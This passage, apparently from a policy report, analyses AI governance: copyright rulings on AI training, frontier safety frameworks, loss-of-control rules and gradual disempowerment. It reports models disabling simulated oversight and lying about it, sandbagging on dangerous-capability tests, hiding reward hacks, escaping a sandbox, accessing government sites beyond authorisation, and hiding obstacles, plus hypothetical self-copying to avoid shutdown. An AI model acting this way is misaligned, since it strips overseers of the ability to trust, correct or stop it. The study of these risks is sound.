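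The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. In September 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, with which it competed directly, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in such cases soon, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for protecting the summaries too broadly.

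A case in New York could matter more, because it concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, opposed the request in a brief, arguing that a market for training licences already exists. If so, each unlicensed use may cost the owner a sale.

#### European rules and rulings

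EU law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns this into instructions for AI developers. Those who sign it promise to:

- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- respect paywalls and keep their web crawlers (programs that collect pages) away from known piracy sites
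- obey machine-readable opt-outs
- take steps to prevent models from reproducing protected works
- name a contact for complaints

Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training data. The summary counters some of the secrecy about training data that fear of lawsuits had encouraged. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

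Compliance is harder than it looks from the list. About 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open collections had wrong or missing licence information. Websites that opt out by blocking AI crawlers often block archives and academic researchers too.

European courts disagree about whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, London's High Court held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover this.

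The EU's highest court has yet to decide its first case on generative AI, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion in November 2026. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

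In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) considered that training an AI model involves copying protected works, but that applying the text and data mining exception would not unreasonably harm their owners. That view favours developers, at least where owners have not opted out.

Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer a question. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explained that these chatbots can infringe publishers' rights if the answer lets readers skip the article or if the chatbot gets around a paywall, though anyone can still use the facts in an article. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objected that Szpunar had assumed publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A small publisher may have the right to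 refuse but depend too heavily on Google's traffic to do so.

### Who can enforce the law

The lack of a summit agreement on a risk matters less when someone can already go to court over it. The writers who sued Anthropic had a legal right, a recognisable loss and a company to sue, so they didn't need a summit declaration from Paris or New Delhi. People whose data ends up in a model are in a weaker position because they may never find out, but a data-protection authority can investigate on their behalf, as Italy's did.

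Nobody has a comparable claim over total energy demand. Residents can object to a data centre that would drain their local water supply, and a planning authority can refuse permission, but the company may then build it elsewhere, leaving the world's electricity use unchanged. Common limits or reporting rules would help more here than another declaration on copyright, yet the summit texts offer only research and voluntary principles.

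Copyright law has gaps as well. Anthropic's settlement covers only about 482,000 works, although the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Many of the copies were duplicates, and the settlement excludes books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. In its London lawsuit, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. Japan, Singapore and Israel have laws that allow more copying for AI, so developers have some choice about where to train.

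Data that a model has already learned is a problem for both privacy and copyright law. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any model. If higher courts adopt the Munich court's view, a model that has memorised a work could itself be illegal to copy or distribute. Developers would then have a strong reason to make unlearning work, or at least to check what a model has memorised before releasing it.

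## How far do the promises cover loss of control?

Governments and companies have promised more about loss of control than about job losses or market concentration, and the EU and California have turned some of those promises into law. Nearly all of the measures concern AI systems that work against the people in charge of them, and they do little about people voluntarily handing decisions over to AI. Even the binding rules mostly let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

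### Three ways to lose control

The International AI Safety Report sorts loss-of-control scenarios by whether an AI system actively undermines human control and, if so, whether someone designed or instructed it to.

| Version | What happens | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Active, unintended | A system resists control although nobody wanted it to | An agent copies itself to another server because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task |
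| Active, intended | Someone builds or instructs a system to resist control | A user orders an agent to ignore all later orders, including the user's own |
| Passive | People delegate decisions and stop checking them | A ministry lets software set welfare payments until no official can explain the amounts |

The likelihood of active loss of control depends on what AI systems can do and on whether they would use those abilities against their overseers. The Report lists ten relevant abilities, including long-term planning, deception, hacking and developing other AI systems. Nobody knows which combination would be enough for loss of control, partly because that depends on the safeguards and on what the system can access.

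A system might use such abilities because its training went wrong. In one study, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write increasingly convincing but increasingly false ones, some with invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong behavior from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded one for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the system went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

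The worry about both mistakes is that a very capable system with almost any wrong goal, even one that sounds harmless, would have a reason to resist its overseers, since they could interfere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Mathematical models partly support this reasoning, but some wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way, and many rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which nobody can observe directly.

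In January 2025, the experts agreed that existing systems could not pose a meaningful risk of active loss of control. They disagreed about the next several years. Some thought the risk was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

### What has changed since January 2025

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added a third factor, the environment in which people use a system. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to cause harm, while an agent that can rent servers, run code and make payments has many. They still saw no immediate risk from the systems of early 2026, because agents lost track of long tasks and models failed some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. In laboratory tests, however, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched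 off simulated oversight and then lied about it.

Some of this is already out of date. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, this length had risen to as much as 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

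Incidents have also happened outside laboratory tests. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had gained access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 without the company noticing (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). That same month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

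These incidents fall well short of loss of control as the Report defines it, because OpenAI could still stop its models. But they weaken the argument that troubling behaviour appears only in tests designed to provoke it.

### How a frontier safety framework works

The main promise about active loss of control is the frontier safety framework, the published plan in which a developer links capabilities to safeguards. The details differ between companies, but the procedure is broadly the same:

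1. The developer describes a capability that would make severe harm possible and sets a threshold for it.
2. It tests its models for that capability, preferably well before they reach the threshold.
3. Managers or a safety committee decide whether a model has reached it.
4. If it has, the developer applies safeguards that it chose in advance, such as closer monitoring, restricted access or better protection against theft.
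5. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer holds back the release or stops training.

The second step needs a safety margin because a model's abilities can grow between tests. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI agents could handle doubled about every seven months, or grew 1.8-fold every six months (2^(6/7)). At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, it grows 3.2-fold in six months (2^(6/3.6)). A developer that still tests every six months therefore needs a much larger margin than before.

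This procedure suits biological weapons better than loss of control. A tester can check whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. For loss of control, the tester also has to find out what the model would do if it had the chance, and the model may behave differently during the test. Companies have dealt with this problem in different ways.

| Framework | Threshold closest to loss of control | What the company said it would do |
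|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | AI research becomes fully automated, or models improve five times as fast as in 2024 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its undermining human control | Monitor the model automatically, and develop further safeguards for models that monitoring can't handle |
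| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | A model has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish a report on the risk; delay development only under certain conditions, including that Anthropic leads the race |

OpenAI treated automated AI research as a warning sign, because models could improve each other too quickly for humans to oversee them. Its example of the top threshold was an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved within four weeks. OpenAI listed self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, but set no thresholds at which they would trigger safeguards.

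Google DeepMind addressed the undermining of human control most directly, but called its approach exploratory. Anthropic's threshold takes into account how much people rely on a model and what they let it access, which fits the third factor in the 2026 edition. Anthropic's promise to stop is the weakest of the three because it depends on competitors' positions.

The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's threshold concerns the speed of research, so a model that deceives its overseers but contributes little to research would not reach it.

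### Promises without penalties

On the coverage scale, the Paris Call of November 2026 rates as "promised" for loss of control because developers committed to build shutdown mechanisms. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, the commitment includes a company's internal use of a model, which matters because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. But it covers only operations "within their control". A developer can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people run, or a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

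The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, but they only recognised the value of better arrangements for reporting "AI control incidents".

Two other texts from September 2026 commit their signers to less. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but none from the United States or China did. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call rates as "studied or advised" because the leaders mostly asked others to act.

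Eight days later, AI executives and President Trump signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose a penalty, so the commitment can't rate higher than "promised". Görgen criticised it as self-regulation with state approval.

### What the law requires

EU law goes further, as providers who follow the AI Act's Code of Practice must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The Code's definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

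A company that follows the Code sets its own risk tiers, tests its model against them and explains to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to act, for instance by withholding or withdrawing the model. It generally has to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside server, to the AI Office within five days. Although the Code is voluntary, the duties in the Act rate as "enforceable" because they are mandatory.

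California's SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they deal with catastrophic risks, explicitly including a model evading the control of its developer or user. The frameworks must cover models that developers use only internally. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

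The law itself sets no capability limit. The state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer that makes vague promises gives the state less to enforce. The fines are also relatively small. A developer counts as large only if it earns more than $500 million a year, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three major proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

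- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

| Measure | Rating for active loss of control | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
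|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Promised, if a company's framework includes the risk | The company |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Studied or advised | Nobody yet |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Promised | The company |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Enforceable | The company, with the AI Office reviewing its reasons |
| California's SB 53 | Enforceable | The company |
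| The three federal proposals | Not in force | Partly a federal regulator |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, would replace the companies' separate thresholds with a common scale. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months, and set the safeguards for each level. The scale is based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. This would solve the problem of differing thresholds, but nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive the way a nuclear regulator can measure how much radioactive material a building contains.

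### How far the tests can be trusted

A threshold protects people only if tests show when a model has crossed it. Bengio and colleagues found that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task, and penalising this behaviour can lead them to hide it instead. A good result may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it detects a test.

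A further difficulty for outsiders is that the company controls the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic let METR disclose the removal, which is better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

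#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

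This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a release even when the company loses money and prestige as a result. Step five of a framework also worked roughly as intended, although OpenAI held the model back because of its behaviour and not because it had become too capable.

The case is less informative about what a company would do if the problem lasted, because the delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released before the shelved one, and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. It also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted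 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Those signs make the tests that cleared the new model somewhat harder to interpret.

OpenAI also chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra anyway would not have broken any agreed limit.

### The proposal for shared limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, may become relative to humans. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence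 than give up human control of the future.

OpenAI argues that without shared rules, a cautious company falls behind. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as OpenAI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

#### Perplexity as a yardstick

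A limit needs something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Models read text as a series of tokens, and at each step they give every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that really came next, then

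perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. If the model raises that probability to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2.

The measure has remained useful while models have outgrown many other tests. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to limits on computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently. A company could stay below a computing limit and still build a much better model.

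Pachocki also published the logarithm of this score for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. If this pace holds and negotiators take a year to agree on a limit, models may already have passed it.

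#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and follow instructions.

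OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining score, but o3 reached 149 on an index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated them the same. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to exploit badly chosen rewards.

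Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, described how a company could game such a limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would look harmless. They still thought a temporary limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI down.

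Pachocki had conceded several problems, including that scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own code, which its competitors don't have. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and the score does not show which dangerous tasks a model can perform.

Both companies seem to accept that perplexity could be only part of a limit. The larger gap is political, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until they or others settle these points, the proposal rates only as "studied or advised".

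### When someone wants AI to take over

Bengio and the other experts pointed out that some people might want an AI system to escape control, although most safeguards are built on the assumption that nobody does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Others might want to cause harm, or to protect a system from outside interference. The report's 2026 edition adds that people who become emotionally attached to an AI system may want to free it from restrictions.

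One person with a sufficiently capable system might be able to cause a loss of control by instructing it to resist interference and ignore any later request to stop. The Report found little work on safeguards against this, but also little evidence of how many people would try.

The existing measures help indirectly. Protection against theft makes leading models harder to obtain, and developers can watch for suspicious instructions on their own services. Neither measure helps once someone has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, and the Paris Call contains no remedy for this danger. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so this form of the risk could arise soon after any model becomes capable enough.

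### When nobody notices that control is gone

Passive loss of control falls outside the frameworks for a different reason. A framework applies to one model that crosses one threshold, but people can lose control through thousands of separate decisions to delegate, each reasonable. Suppose a bank lets AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, a court uses it to draft rulings because the backlog is long, and a ministry uses it to write the budget because other ministries do. After ten years, there may be nobody left who could do the work or judge whether the AI does it well, even though no model has disobeyed anyone.

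SB 53 would not apply to people's complete dependence on a model, because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under the EU's Code, someone could argue that people who depend completely on a model have lost the ability to shut it down. But the causes of loss of control the Code lists all concern the model, not its users.

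Other laws protect human judgement in particular cases. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a machine. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). These rules can keep a person involved in a decision about a loan, but they don't limit how much a society delegates to machines overall.

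Altman and Pachocki have at least recognised the issue. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn* quotes them as writing, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They called such a future "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", but this opinion doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

#### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of how passive loss of control could become permanent. The paper's starting point is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out an order.

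If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less. A company that keeps human managers loses customers to competitors that don't, and a country that slows automation falls behind its rivals. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

Changes in one area also speed up changes in another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-produced media can persuade people to accept those laws. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that people could permanently lose their influence, and possibly their livelihoods, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

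Critics reply that people with obedient AI systems could ask those systems what was going wrong and use them to organise a response. They would also keep their property and votes. Shareholders already control companies in which they do no work, and pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries. On this view, the more realistic danger is that a few people who own the AI gain power over everyone else, which is serious but not a loss of human control as such.

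In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit answered that such replies tend to move the difficult part of the problem elsewhere. For example, someone who expects AI advisers to protect voters may be assuming that governments will keep listening to voters, which is what is in doubt. The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness, because pensioners live among working people who expect to retire and so have an interest in keeping the promise.

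The argument is convincing about incentives but less so about permanence. Slow change gives people time to notice and object, and democracies have sometimes taken power back from institutions that no longer served them. But those reversals usually depended on people whose work or obedience somebody needed, and it's unclear whether they could succeed without such leverage. Nobody has good data to settle this, and Kulveit and colleagues conceded that no concrete plan existed for preventing the outcome. They suggested measuring how much influence people still have and limiting the use of AI in some important roles.

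Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later joined the writing group of the 2026 edition. That edition's chapter on loss of control still mentions the passive version only in a footnote, which refers readers to the chapter on human autonomy.

One company, Anthropic, has begun to take measurements of this kind about itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of Anthropic's research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check these figures, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Banks, courts and ministries do not have to publish comparable figures about the decisions they delegate to AI.

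## Why do some named risks have no agreed measure?

The firmest promises about AI mostly concern things a company can do to its own model, such as testing it, protecting it from theft or switching it off. No company can keep people in work or make a market competitive on its own. This limit on what companies can do explains the missing measures better than weak evidence does, and probably better than the severity of the risks. It does not explain why governments, which have power over jobs and markets, promised so little at the summits. The most likely reasons are conflicting interests and the difficulty of getting many countries to agree.

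### What larger counts show

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts, most of them American, by which of 24 risks they address. The texts come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI policy documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the Initiative's researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

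*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents from the archive, dated January 2020 to January 2026. It separates brief mentions of a risk from "good coverage", meaning a clear description of measures against the risk, usually at least a paragraph long.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
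|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 1 |

Environmental harm, employment and concentrated power together received good coverage in at most ten federal documents, or 1.5% of the total. The international texts also give these risks little coverage. Loss of control stands out in the international texts but not in the federal documents, where AI that pursues its own goals is mentioned in as many documents as environmental harm. The loss of human agency, which includes people handing key decisions to AI, comes up more often than either.

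Some of the material on loss of control probably counted under "dangerous capabilities", a separate category that includes deception and self-replication and that 40 documents covered well. Even so, federal lawmakers and officials paid most attention to security. Hung and colleagues observed that risks such as security weaknesses and privacy violations fit established regulatory categories, so officials could build on those.

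The table understates how well jobs and market power are governed, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as American antitrust and unemployment insurance laws. The list of 24 risks has no separate entry for copyright or for the AI R&D divide, and the table counts a minor bill as much as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledged that the language model also tended to record coverage where a document only used the vocabulary of governance. That error would make the counts too high, so the very low ones are more believable.

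*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, made a smaller comparison that also covered international texts and company frameworks. It scored 21 documents, including the Bletchley Declaration, the EU AI Act and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. Alignment and control risks averaged 1.04, the highest of eight risk groups, and economic risks averaged 0.30, the lowest. Only 2% of the 168 combinations of document and risk group (three or four combinations) reached the top score.

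One person assigned these scores, but published the reasons for each. The same person chose the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which favours risks from the most advanced models. Still, the ranking agrees with the ratings of the summit texts, and even the best-covered group scored barely higher than a mere mention would.

### Which remedies researchers have studied

Academics had written about the economic risks, so a lack of literature can't explain why negotiators overlooked them. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 documents, selected from 1,781 they found in three academic databases. They sorted the risks into 13 categories, including the economy, the environment and concentrated power as well as control, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, including dependence on a few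 providers and the dominance of a few models. They read the documents quickly for this first version, many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the researchers did not judge how plausible any risk was. The taxonomy therefore shows what academics discuss, but it is little evidence of which dangers are real.

Remedies are another matter. In the same month, Risto Uuk and a different group published a survey of experts on 27 ways to reduce systemic risks in the EU sense. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked about four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Three measures did best:

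| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before a model's release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before a model's release | 62–87% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. But Uuk and colleagues had told them to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, conditions that voluntary promises lack. Only 76 of the 303 experts they approached took part, and about six of the 76 worked in industry.

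All 27 measures are actions a developer would take. The survey did not ask about unemployment, market concentration, the environment or the AI R&D divide, though one risk it did cover, disruption of critical sectors, overlaps with the report's single points of failure. A diplomat looking for measures that AI experts endorse would therefore find a list for biological weapons but nothing for job losses. Labour economists have produced evidence on wage insurance and retraining, but they rarely attend meetings on AI safety.

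### Is the evidence too weak?

Each possible explanation for the gap implies something different about which risks should have firm promises.

| Explanation | Risks that should have the firmest promises |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence | The best-documented ones |
| Severity | Those that could do the most harm |
| Place of action | Those that one signer can reduce alone |
| Interest | Those that cost the signers least to address |
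| Politics | Those on which few countries disagree |

The strength of the evidence for a risk does not explain whether it has agreed measures. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described loss of control as unusually ambiguous, and its experts disagreed about whether it was plausible, yet this risk has attracted the most concrete promises. Privacy violations were already well established, but the statements signed in Paris and New Delhi did not address them.

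Weak evidence helps explain the form of some promises. Governments supported observatories for jobs and energy use partly because they lacked data. But a government that lacks data can still say in advance what it will do if the data turn out badly. Frontier safety frameworks work this way, and so does some labour policy. In the United States, for example, unemployment benefits can last longer in states where unemployment passes a set rate. No summit text includes a similar trigger for job losses from AI.

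### Are the other risks less severe?

A government can have good reason to act on weak evidence if the possible harm is large enough. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths averages out to 1,000 deaths, which most governments would spend a lot to prevent. A government also has more reason to act early if the harm would be irreversible, as a permanent loss of control over AI would be. By contrast, a government that waits too long to help dismissed workers can still compensate them, at least in part.

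Governments and companies have made far fewer promises about concentrated power than they would have if severity decided what they promised. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

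On average, the experts estimated an 18% chance that concentrated power would lead to a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before, and about a 17% chance for misaligned AI. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate for misaligned AI fell to 9%, while those for unemployment and inequality, concentrated power, and environmental harm were 11% or 12%, about the same as for weapons and dangerous capabilities.

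These numbers need caution because the experts were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more about it than other people do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The uncertainty range is wide, at 12% to 25% for concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues did not define the countermeasures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

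The definition of catastrophe matters even more. If 2.7 million workers each earned $7,500 a year less, their combined loss would pass $100 billion in five years without anyone dying. The scale had no level above "catastrophic", so such a loss got the same rating as human extinction. A diplomat who cares mainly about extinction could accept every number in the survey and still rank loss of control as the top risk.

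Severity therefore partly explains why some risks have no agreed measure, but only if "severity" means the very worst outcomes. Even then, it doesn't explain why the signers promised almost nothing about passive loss of control, which could also be permanent.

### Who is able to act?

Active and passive loss of control could both be irreversible, and researchers have little firm evidence about either, but they differ in who can act on them. For active loss of control, a single developer can test whether its model resists a shutdown and build a switch that works. Passive loss of control comes from ministries, banks and courts relying too much on AI, which no developer can stop. The promises closely follow this difference, which is the best evidence that who can act affects whether a risk has an agreed measure.

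Environmental law similarly has rules for individual data centres but none for the total electricity that data centres use. In finance, EU authorities can inspect an individual critical supplier but have no comparable way to respond when several companies' models make the same mistakes.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* reaches a similar conclusion, that governance depends more on what institutions can already do than on the size of the risk. AI companies already run safety tests and publish reports on their models, so the people who draft commitments use those tools. Help for displaced workers requires labour ministries, schools and benefit offices to cooperate, which is much harder to arrange at a two-day summit.

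Developers' limited power does not fully explain the missing measures. Governments signed most of the summit texts, and they can extend unemployment benefits or block mergers without a developer's permission. Companies could also have promised much more within their own power, such as publishing how much electricity their models use or warning hospitals before switching a model off, but no summit text contains either promise.

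Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned developers of general-purpose AI high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks, including the economic ones. Yet the researchers concluded that harms arising from market structure belong to competition policy and labour protection more than to a developer's safety team. A company can contribute heavily to a problem that it cannot solve alone, and it can still promise to do its part in solving it.

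### What signers would have to give up

A company that promised to limit its own market power would lose customers. The forum writer gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.3 out of 3 each for alignment and control. For economic risks, the writer gave Anthropic's document 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0. The writer argued that companies address the risks that overlap with their commercial interests, since a company that can deploy its models safely can keep building larger ones.

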